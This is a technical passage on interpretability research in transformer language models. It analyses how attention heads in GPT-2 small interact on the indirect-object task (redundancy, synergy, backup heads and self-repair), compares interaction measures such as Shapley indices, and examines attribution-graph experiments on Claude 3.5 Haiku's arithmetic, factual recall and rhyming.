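The ten heads are the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. The loss is the negative of the logit difference, averaged over 30 IOI prompts, so a gain of 1 means adding the head raises the logit difference by 1 point. Aghilar and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average activation over 30 other sentences in which no name repeats, and left the model's other 134 heads and its MLP layers running as usual. They repeated the procedure on five samples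 of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

| Head | Role | Smallest gain (U) | Gain alone | Largest gain | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L7H3 | S-inhibition | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.652 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
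| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 0.457 | 1.130 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 0.422 | 1.270 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.156 | 0.320 | 1.116 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0.441 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads help in every context, and they help several times as much in the best context as they do alone. This fits the chain of dependence that earlier work found.

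The name movers look surprisingly weak. L9H9 has almost no gain alone, although it had the largest effect of any head under denoising. Denoising pastes in an output that L9H9 computed on the clean prompt, after the S-inhibition heads had steered it toward the right name. In the ten-head experiment, L9H9 computes its output with those heads ablated, so it probably has little information about which name to copy.

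L9H6 is the outlier. It raises the logit difference by at most 0.191, and in its worst context it lowers it by 1.214. Its R is the largest in the table, but substitution can account for only 0.153 of that, because substitution by other heads can reduce a head's gain to zero but not below. The remaining 1.214 is the amount by which L9H6 harms the output in its worst context. Aghilar and colleagues attribute the negative value to L9H6's role as a backup, but the original IOI study classed it as one of the three main name movers. The harm seems real, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that removing L9H6 from the intact model improved the output.

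The main finding Aghilar and colleagues present is that L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 matter in combination, though activation patching barely detects them. By activation patching they mean measuring the gain from one head while the other nine are ablated. Researchers who test one head at a time more often remove it from the intact model, and the tables don't include the gain measured that way, with the other nine heads working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results showed that, at least for L4H11, this ordinary removal test is enough to show that the head matters.

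### Which pairs are redundant

Aghilar and colleagues also measured how each pair interacts in each of its 256 contexts:

interaction(i, j | context) = gain(i | context plus j) − gain(i | context).

This is an interaction under restoration, so it is positive if each head helps more when the other works. A pair's S is its largest positive interaction in any context, and its R is the size of its most negative one. A pair can have both. The table gives averages over all pairs with the same two roles.

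| Roles | Pairs | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| S-inhibition and name mover | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Induction and name mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

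The most redundant pair is L5H5 and L3H0, with S − R = −0.226. Both heads signal that a name has occurred twice, by different routes, and having one head working did not noticeably increase the other's effect in any context. This is good evidence that they are partial substitutes. L3H0 alone has a gain of 0.320, so L5H5 can replace at most about two-thirds of L3H0's effect.

Aghilar and colleagues name L5H5 and L7H3 as the most synergistic pair, with S − R = 0.193. That can't be right, because their table gives 0.282 for L5H5 and L4H11. The four pairs of L5H5 with an S-inhibition head average 0.380, so if the pair with L7H3 has 0.193, the other three must average about 0.44. L8H6 is a likely partner for L5H5 in the strongest pair, since it was the S-inhibition head that interacted most strongly with L5H5 in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' study.

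Before the experiment, they predicted that pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads would be mostly redundant, and that pairs from different steps of the circuit would be mostly synergistic. They report that both predictions held, but the first failed, because synergy exceeds redundancy for pairs of name movers and for pairs of S-inhibition heads. The second held clearly for the heads that detect the repeated name paired with the S-inhibition heads that use their signal, but only barely for S-inhibition heads paired with name movers.

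High synergy between two name movers doesn't necessarily mean that they cooperate. All three name movers do harm in some contexts, so a positive interaction may only mean that this harm shrinks.

Redundancy is also the part of the method with the weakest support from tests with known answers. Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on data with eight inputs, some of them designed to be redundant or synergistic. Their estimates correlated with the intended pattern at 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for synergy between pairs, but at only 0.19 for the redundancy of single inputs and 0.26 for redundancy between pairs. The method may not be at fault, because a network trained on two near-copies of an input can learn to add half of each, making the copies redundant in the data but additive in the network.

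### The case against a single score

Most methods for finding interactions give each pair of components one number, positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. Many build on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A component's Shapley value is its average gain over all the orders in which the components could be added. The related Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over contexts. The table applies both measures to the toy outputs from earlier sections, each worth 4 points.

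| Arrangement | Shapley value of A and of B | Shapley interaction index | U, R, S for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 2 | −4 | 0, 4, 0 |
| The output requires both | 2 | 4 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Each adds 2 | 2 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 |

The Shapley value is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether a component is replaceable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes this point about whole models. If two identical models can each achieve a score of 1, both have a Shapley value of 1/2, even though an operator could delete either one without lowering the score. Two models that each independently contributed 1/2 would have the same Shapley values.

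The interaction index distinguishes the three arrangements. Aghilar and colleagues show where it fails using a three-input XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose each input that isn't fixed is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average output then stays at 1/2 until all three inputs are fixed. So the interaction between two inputs is 0 while the third is random. Once the third is fixed, the interaction is +1/2 if the correct output is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. The Shapley interaction index averages the values from these two contexts, which gives +1/4 or −1/4. Other indices, such as Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP, give every pair 0 when they also score triples.

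The profile uses squared error as the loss. The loss averages 1/2 if any input is random and is 0 if all three are fixed. Each input has a gain of 1/2 when the other two are fixed and no gain otherwise, so its profile is (0, 0, 1/2), which is pure synergy.

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a single pair score is the wrong kind of output for describing cooperation. The example supports a narrower claim, because the indices that give pairs 0 assign the whole effect to the triple, and only someone who ignores the triple's score would miss it. The index changes sign between +1/4 and −1/4 because they calculate it from the output. If they calculated it from the loss, it would always be 1/4. A two-input XOR also gives the profile (0, 0, 1/2), so the profile doesn't show whether the effect takes two inputs or three. Jansma's atoms do show this, because they assign the whole effect to {1,2,3}.

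They also report that, on a network trained to compute this XOR, the profile recovers up to 412 times as much signal as pair scores. This ratio compares the size of U, R and S with the size of a pair score. It is highest for Faith-SHAP, whose pair score should be exactly zero for a perfect XOR, so it mostly reflects how closely the trained network approximates one.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives a more troubling example. Take an OR gate with both inputs at 1, and an AND gate with the first input at 1 and the second at 0. When inputs that aren't fixed are random, the interaction is −1/4 in both cases, although the second input makes the first unnecessary in the OR gate and blocks it in the AND gate. The profile doesn't distinguish the two cases either when the loss is the output with its sign reversed, as it was for GPT-2. In both gates, fixing the first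 input raises the average output by 1/4 if the second is random and has no effect if the second is already fixed, so the first input's profile is (0, 1/4, 0). A head with a high R may therefore have a substitute, or another head may be blocking it.

To tell the two apart, Oh also measures the effect of the other features without the one in question. That feature is redundant if the others reproduce most of its lost effect, and blocked if they don't. In tests on functions with known logic, this approach identified the right mechanism in about three-quarters of cases, while interaction values alone never did. Oh's labels worked about equally well whether they were calculated from Shapley interaction values or Shapley-based attributions. This suggests the problem is relying on one number per pair, whichever method produces it.

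A single score per pair can still show that three inputs interact. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, add features to a model in random orders and score each pair from −1 (synergy) to +1 (redundancy). When the output was the product of three inputs, all three pairs scored about −0.7. Shamail and McWhite interpret this pattern as a sign of a three-way effect, although three separate pairwise products might produce similar scores.

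### Sampling when there are too many combinations

Measuring every combination is practical only up to about ten heads. The ten-head experiment took about a quarter of a second per combination, and at that speed, measuring every combination in the full 26-head circuit would take around 190 days for each sample of prompts. Aghilar and colleagues therefore designed the method to work from a sample of combinations.

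An interaction is a difference between four losses, and random variation in each loss can be much larger than the interaction itself. Diamond sampling reduces this problem by measuring all four losses in the same context and with the same replacement values. If a particular choice of context and values adds 5 to every loss, the four errors cancel. The method works when sets of components that differ by one component have more similar losses than sets that differ by two. This condition held for all 45 pairs of the ten heads, and diamond sampling reduced the variance for these pairs by a factor of between 108 and 9,807. The condition failed for the three-input XOR, where the variance rose slightly.

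These factors overstate the method's advantage, because the comparison draws a separate context for each of the four losses, which few researchers would do. They also apply to a pair's average interaction over contexts, whereas the profile depends on the extremes. A sample that misses the most extreme context gives a U that is too high or an S that is too low. Searching step by step can also miss synergy. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues add one partner at a time and stop when the next makes no difference. Van Santen and colleagues point out that this finds no synergy in a three-input XOR, because no single partner changes anything.

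Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to all 26 heads as well, and the profiles of the original ten changed considerably.

| Head | Ten heads: smallest, alone, largest | 26 heads: smallest, alone, largest |
|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | −0.271, −0.052, 0.534 | −0.573, −0.525, 2.035 |
| L9H6 | −1.214, 0.153, 0.191 | −1.061, −0.299, 0.346 |
| L8H6 | 0.320, 0.467, 1.815 | 0.016, 0.017, 2.585 |
| L5H5 | 0.222, 0.369, 1.508 | 0.037, 0.357, 3.373 |

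"Alone" means something different in each run. In the ten-head run, the other 16 heads of the circuit were always working, including most of the backup name movers, so L8H6 still had heads to steer when the other nine were ablated. In the 26-head run, ablating the other 25 left it no heads in the circuit to steer, and its gain alone fell almost to zero. A head's profile therefore describes the head relative to a chosen group. Aghilar and colleagues swapped some of the ten heads for others and found that the ranking of roles hardly changed, but the sizes of U, R and S are less stable.

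Every context in the ten-head run is also a possible context in the 26-head run, with the extra 16 heads all working. With the same prompts and a complete search, adding those heads could not raise a head's smallest gain or lower its largest. L9H6's smallest gain rose from −1.214 to −1.061, so the 26-head sample probably missed the context where its gain is smallest.

The larger run also includes the negative name movers. Their pairs with S-inhibition heads have an average S − R of about −0.88, which Aghilar and colleagues interpret as redundancy. The single-head results suggest otherwise, because L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.052 when it is the only one of the 26 heads active, but lowers it by 2.016 in its worst context. The interaction is negative whenever the S-inhibition heads turn a helpful head into a harmful one, even if neither type of head can replace the other.

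L11H2 also changes direction, with gains from −0.538 to 0.409. The maximum is positive, which confirms that this backup head can help, but the profile doesn't show which heads have to be missing first.

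## Dormant backup heads: removing a known group first

A researcher who already knows one group of important heads can find its backups by removing the group and seeing which other heads start to matter, without trying every combination. Gong and colleagues turned this idea into a method called conditional co-ablation. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, both from the intact model and from a model without the known group, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows once the group is gone.

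### The score and its cost

Removing a head changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Gong and colleagues reduce this change to one number, its size. The size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gives it. A change that raises every logit equally has size 0, because it leaves the probabilities as they were. For a candidate head u and a known group S,

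growth(u) = size(effect of u after S is removed) − size(effect of u in the intact model).

A head that matters equally in both states scores 0, however important it is.

Gong and colleagues prove with an example that measuring heads one at a time in the intact model can't replace measuring them after the known group is removed. Let q be 1 if the known group works and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for a backup. The output is q + (1 − q)b, which is an OR gate, and a third component n has no influence on it. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient of the output with respect to b is 0. The same is true of n, which can also have the same activation as the backup. Once the group is removed, the output equals b, so removing the backup as well changes the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still changes nothing.

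The method needs two runs of the model per candidate. GPT-2 small has 141 candidates besides the three name movers, and testing them all takes 283 runs of the prompt set, not counting the run of the intact model. Scoring the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU.

### What the change in effect adds up

With the group treated as a single component, the change in a head's effect is the ordinary interaction between the head and the group:

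change(u) = effect(S and u) − effect(S) − effect(u).

The joint effect of S and u is the sum of the interactions among all subsets of those heads, counting each head's individual effect as an interaction of one. Subtracting the effect of S removes every term without u, and subtracting the effect of u removes the term for u alone. The remainder is the sum of all interactions that involve u and at least one member of S. For the three name movers there are seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one among all four heads.

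Two runs per candidate give the sum of the seven interaction terms but not their separate values. If a candidate can replace one name mover by itself, the sum may consist of a single pairwise interaction. If all four heads are interchangeable, the pairwise and three-way terms are zero and the sum comes entirely from the four-way interaction. Jansma's decomposition would assign these two cases to different antichains, even when the growth is the same. Interactions with opposite signs can also cancel. Separating the seven terms for every candidate would take 1,135 runs instead of 283, and the number of runs per candidate doubles with each head added to the group.

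The ranking also ignores the direction of an effect and uses only its size. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, for example, removing the name movers changes the effect of L11H2 from −0.36 to +0.24. The effect changes by 0.60, but a score based on the logit difference alone would decrease, since 0.24 is smaller than 0.36. The actual score covers the whole vocabulary, so L11H2 may still rank well, but the identity above applies to the change in effect, not to the growth in its size.

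### Name movers and backups as two groups

Gong and colleagues also removed whole groups of heads from GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with zeros. The intact model's logit difference on their IOI prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their single effects, whereas the effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive. The surplus of 0.63 comes entirely from the interaction between the two groups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The heads within each group overlap slightly, which reduces the surplus by 0.02 and 0.07.

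These figures are enough to calculate a two-part version of Jansma's decomposition, which Gong and colleagues did not do. They also give the effects of restoring each group after removing both. Restoring a group means letting its heads run again on the same prompt, so nothing else differs between the two starting points.

| Intervention | Effect of name movers, of backups, of both | Redundant | Unique to backups | Synergistic | Interaction |
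|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | 0.28, 0.30, 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 1.00 | +0.72 |
| Restoring | 1.00, 1.02, 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.72 |

The name movers have no unique effect in either direction. Under removal, 77% of the effect is synergistic. Some of that could come from the minimum rule, which gives some synergy even when effects simply add. At the other extreme, where the redundant effect is set to zero, synergy is still 0.72 points, or 55% of the total, so the two groups are substitutes to a large extent.

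The table also shows that "dormant" is too strong a word for the backups. Removing all eight from the intact model lowers the logit difference slightly more than removing the three name movers does, so a researcher could not identify the backup group from the joint effects alone. The groups differ in how much they write directly to the output. In the intact model, the name movers directly contribute 2.52 points of logit difference and the backups 0.57.

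### How well the ranking finds the backups

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Best attribution method on the intact model | 0.665 |
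| Size of effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Growth after removing a matched wrong group | about 0.40 |

The wrong groups are the 16 triples of heads, out of 5,000 random ones, that came closest to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing one of these triples disturbs the model about as much as removing the name movers but doesn't expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

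Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, so a ranking with a high AUC can still have many errors at the top. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads are backups. Some of the misses may be due to the labels, because three of the eight heads labeled as backups barely interact with the name movers. Ranking by the ratio of the two sizes instead of their difference raises the AUC to 0.984, but the ratio is unstable for heads whose intact effect is close to zero.

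The comparison with the intact model is less one-sided than it appears in the table. The proof covers activations, gradients and single ablations, but researchers can also rank heads by their attention to the indirect object, which requires no intervention and gives an AUC of 0.96. This ranking requires knowing what name movers do, whereas conditional co-ablation does not. The labels also favor conditional co-ablation, because the original IOI study identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of five backups from attention patterns, copying behavior and weak direct contributions in the intact model. Growth found them with an AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single ablation. However, choosing heads with weak contributions puts single ablation at a disadvantage, so only the 0.983 is strong evidence.

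Gong and colleagues also tested whether the top eight heads fill the gap in an incomplete circuit. They ran a circuit without backups, removed the name movers from it, and compared the loss with the loss in the full model. The two losses differed by 0.47 points. Adding the top eight heads reduced the gap to 0.24, and adding the eight named backups reduced it to 0.30. But adding heads chosen for their large effects after the removal, only one of which was a named backup, reduced it to 0.18. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the right heads, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge.

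They also removed the name movers together with the top eight and compared the result with that of removing the name movers and the named backups. They describe the match as close, but on a typical prompt the two logit differences were 0.99 points apart, compared with 1.24 for random heads. Freezing heads, which means holding them at their intact outputs so that they can't respond to the removal, shows more clearly that the top eight carry part of the model's compensation. Freezing the top eight lowered the logit difference by 0.90 points, compared with 0.57 for the named backups and 0.27 for random heads.

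### What self-repair consists of

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguished two ways a later component can keep the output unchanged when an earlier one is removed. Suppose the earlier component normally writes u. Under erasure, the later component always writes the opposite of whatever it receives, so the total is 0 before and after the removal. Under true self-repair, the later component writes nothing until the earlier one is removed, and then writes u, so the total stays at u.

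*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) added another mechanism, LayerNorm, the normalization step that divides the residual stream by its overall magnitude. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides the other contributions by a smaller number, and they end up larger even if no other component changes its output. Suppose one head contributes 2 points to the logit difference and the rest of the model contributes 3. If removing the head reduces the stream's magnitude by 10%, the other contributions grow from 3 to 3.33, and the logit difference falls by 1.67 instead of 2.

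Rescaling seems to explain only a small part of the backups' growth. When Gong and colleagues fixed every LayerNorm's statistics at their intact values, the named backups kept 81% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983. In a different task, where models judge statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

Most of the disagreement is about whether backups switch on or were already active. Ahmad and colleagues hold that they were already active, which amounts to partial erasure, and tested this by weakening an earlier component's signal in steps. A component that switches on should not respond until the weakening reaches some threshold, whereas one that was already opposing the signal should respond linearly. Across four models, lines fitted to the response at three signal strengths predicted it at two others with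 a median error of 9% of the response's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in quarter steps and measured the average damage from removing one named backup at each step. It was 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 points. This almost constant increase fits a straight line and shows no sign of a threshold, although they describe the backups as dormant heads waking up. The average covers eight heads, so some of them could still have thresholds.

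The named backups also account for only about half of the increase in the remaining heads' direct contribution after the name movers are removed. The backups' contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 points (+1.11), and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39 (+1.16). Much of the second increase probably comes from the negative name mover L10H7, which stops lowering the right answer's score.

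*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how the balance between backups and such suppressing heads changes with model size. In each of six Pythia models, the researchers removed enough of the heads that copy the right name to take away roughly 0.8 points of direct contribution. They then repeated the removal with the responding heads frozen.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss when all heads can respond | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressing heads frozen |
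|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model recovers completely from the damage, mostly because its suppressing heads suppress less. In the largest model, about two-thirds of the damage reaches the output, although freezing the backups still increases it. Testing heads one at a time may therefore underestimate their effects more in small models than in large ones. Compensation also involves more heads in large models. A single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response in Pythia-1B, while reaching that share took 34 heads in Pythia-12B. A method that scores candidates one at a time therefore has smaller effects to detect in large models.

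### Other mechanisms and other models

Only GPT-2 small's name movers have documented backups, so Gong and colleagues needed a different standard for the other groups. They removed four groups in turn (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), using three kinds of prompt for each. For every remaining head, they measured how much extra damage freezing it caused and compared this with its growth score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, and below 0.07 for the other two groups. In general, growth only weakly predicts which heads compensate, although it works well for the documented name-mover backups.

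The test on eight models outside the GPT-2 family also gives only limited evidence that growth identifies backup heads. In each model, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads with high growth, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated text. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as with ten random heads. But choosing heads by a gradient-based estimate of their importance in the intact model worked about as well, with an average ratio of 6.9, compared with 6.7 for growth. Any ten heads that matter for copying would do well on this test, whether or not they matter more after the induction heads are gone. Gong and colleagues had themselves rejected the amount of damage as a standard for identifying backups in the IOI task.

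### A community of induction heads

Wang's community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small provides better evidence that groups of heads share the work of copying. Removing the whole community does more damage than removing its three parts separately. Removing it whole eliminated 94.7% of the model's gain from repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9% for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

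The 24 heads that are neither induction heads nor the previous-token head L4H11 matter far more once L4H11 is removed. Removing them from the intact model destroys 13.5% of the gain, but this does not show that they matter, because one of the five random sets matched to them destroyed 36.1%. Wang did not test the heads individually, so their separate roles remain unknown.

Wang repeated the experiment on five more models, finding a community in each from the weights alone. The table divides each community into the heads among the model's five strongest induction heads and the rest. The figures show the percentage of the copying gain that was destroyed. A value above 100% means the model predicts the repeated text worse than the original.

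| Model | Heads in community | Induction heads | Rest | Whole community | Interaction | Random heads from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +5.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | −62.9 | 63.5 |
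| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 | −24.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | −35.5 | 2.9 |

In every model, removing the whole community destroys at least 86% of the copying gain, while removing only its strongest induction heads destroys at most 64%. The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence because removing random heads also destroys most of that model's gain, which Wang treats as a caveat. The community in Pythia-2.8B contains 43% of the model's heads, so identifying it does little to narrow down where copying happens.

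The surplus damage replicates less well. With this split, GPT-2 medium and large are the only models where removing both parts together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. In the other four models the effects overlap, partly because removing the rest of the community leaves little further damage to do. GPT-2 medium shows compensation most clearly. Removing its five induction heads causes a 4.7% loss in the intact model and an 18.0% loss, almost four times as much, once the rest of the community is gone. Even then, most of the copying depends on heads that a search for typical induction heads would have missed.

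### Choosing the group to remove

Conditional co-ablation finds backups only for a group that the researcher supplies, but the group doesn't have to be complete. Removing one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, and removing two gave 0.97. Including unrelated heads in the group does more harm than omitting name movers. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A researcher with an uncertain circuit is therefore better off removing only the well-established heads.

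A greedy search can build the group one head at a time. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used one to look for heads that retrieve domain names and IP addresses from a prompt. At each step, they removed the head whose removal caused the largest further drop in the right answer's log-probability, with all the previously chosen heads still removed. They stopped after ten heads, or earlier if a step added less than 5% of the first head's effect. Once the search has removed a primary head, it can find that head's backup in the next step.

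The search still depends on testing heads individually at the start. Kadir and colleagues considered only the 30 heads with the largest individual effects, which would probably exclude a perfectly dormant backup. Considering all heads would include the backup but would not help with two perfect substitutes, because removing either one alone has no effect and so gives no basis for choosing it first.

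## Features in Claude 3.5 Haiku: groups of features as the units

The computational graph that Jansma suggested decomposing is made of features. A feature is a learned unit that responds to something narrower than a whole head or MLP layer does, such as text about Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

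### Building an attribution graph

A neuron in an MLP layer usually responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network of features that imitates the MLP layers. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer. If the sum is above a threshold, the feature is active and adds to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalizes activity, so most features stay inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

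A replacement model uses the transcoder's features in place of the original MLP layers, and it only approximates the original model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy in two ways. At each layer and position, they add a constant, called an error node, equal to the real MLP output minus the imitation. They also freeze the attention patterns and the number each normalization step divides by at their values in the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

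An attribution graph is a drawing of this corrected copy. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Because attention and normalization are frozen, one feature acts directly on another only through fixed weights:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The edges into a feature add up to a sum, and the feature is active only if that sum exceeds its threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where their contents came from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

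Ameisen and colleagues test these groups in the original model. They multiply a group's activations by a chosen factor, calculate how the MLP outputs would change, and insert the changed outputs over a range of layers, with attention patterns still frozen. A factor of 0 is a zero ablation. They often needed −1 or −2 to change the answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. A negative factor removes a group's signal and also adds the opposite one, so its effect isn't comparable with that of an ablation.

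### Two paths to one sum

To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit in parallel. Some features track the approximate size of the numbers and activate features for a sum near 92. Others respond to the final 6 and the final 9, and together they activate features for a sum that ends in 5. The two paths together activate features for a sum that ends in 95.

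Ameisen and colleagues set one group at a time to the opposite of its normal activation. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The answer became 98, which ends in the digit the model would get by adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. Suppressing the approximate-size features disrupted the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

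Both paths matter, but whether their joint effect is synergistic depends on how a researcher measures the output. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are 100 possible answers. The size path narrows them to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, the last-digit path narrows them to the ten that end in 5, and the model picks at random from the answers that remain.

| Paths that work | Remaining answers | Probability of 95 | Logarithm (base 10) |
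|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Size only | 10 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Last digit only | 10 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Neither | 100 | 0.01 | −2 |

Restoring one path raises the probability by 0.09 and restoring both raises it by 0.99, so the interaction under restoration is 0.81 and the effect looks strongly synergistic. On the logarithmic scale, each path adds 1 and the interaction is zero. The logit difference also depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison. Comparing 95 with 97 would attribute the whole effect to the last-digit path, since the size path allows both numbers, while comparing it with 85 would attribute the whole effect to the size path.

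Haiku's paths may be partly additive in this way, because features on each path directly raise the logits of the answers that fit. The features for 95 could add a real interaction if they need input from both paths to pass their thresholds. Suppressing both paths together would help distinguish these possibilities, but Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the groups separately.

### "Texas" and "say a capital"

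Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" also activate a group labeled "say a capital", which raises the logits of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the logit of "Austin", directly and through another group labeled "say Austin". The Dallas features also activate "say Austin" without going through Texas, but this path is weaker.

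*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the intact model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. The researchers suppressed each group separately, with a factor of −2. Suppressing the Dallas group made the model answer with other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing the Texas group or the "say a capital" group cut the probability of "Austin" to 1% in one case and 6% in the other.

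These two losses, 97 and 92 points, add up to 189, but suppressing both groups can't lower the probability by more than 98. The interaction under removal is therefore −91 points or lower, which suggests that each group depends on the other, although, as with the sum, this may come from the probability scale. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 3.9 at 98%, −2.8 at 6% and −4.6 at 1%. If the two drops in log-odds add, suppressing both groups would bring the log-odds to about −11, a probability below one in ten thousand. If each group is useless without the other, the probability would stay near 1%. Telling these cases apart requires suppressing both groups together, which the experiment did not include.

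Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. The same procedure with Georgia gave "Atlanta" (78%). These results are good evidence that the Texas group determines which state's capital the model names. However, they don't show that the groups interact, because "Sacramento" would also be the top answer if one group raised the scores of words about California, the other raised the scores of capitals, and the two contributions added.

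In a test on a rhyming poem, the researchers did suppress two groups of features together. Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the second line began. "Rabbit" had a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed these to 2% and 95%. When the researchers suppressed both groups, neither word was among the four most likely endings, and the fourth had a probability of only 3%.

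Suppressing the "rabbit" features lowers the probability of ending on either "rabbit" or "habit" by 3 points, and suppressing both groups lowers it by at least 94. The effect of suppressing "habit" alone is not reported, but it would have to be a reduction of at least 91 points for the interaction to be zero or negative. That is implausible for a word with a probability of 19%, so the two groups are almost certainly substitutes for this output. If the output is the probability of "rabbit" alone, they are rivals instead. The factor of −10 was also extreme, so the size of the effect is little evidence of how the model normally operates.

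### The experiment that a decomposition needs

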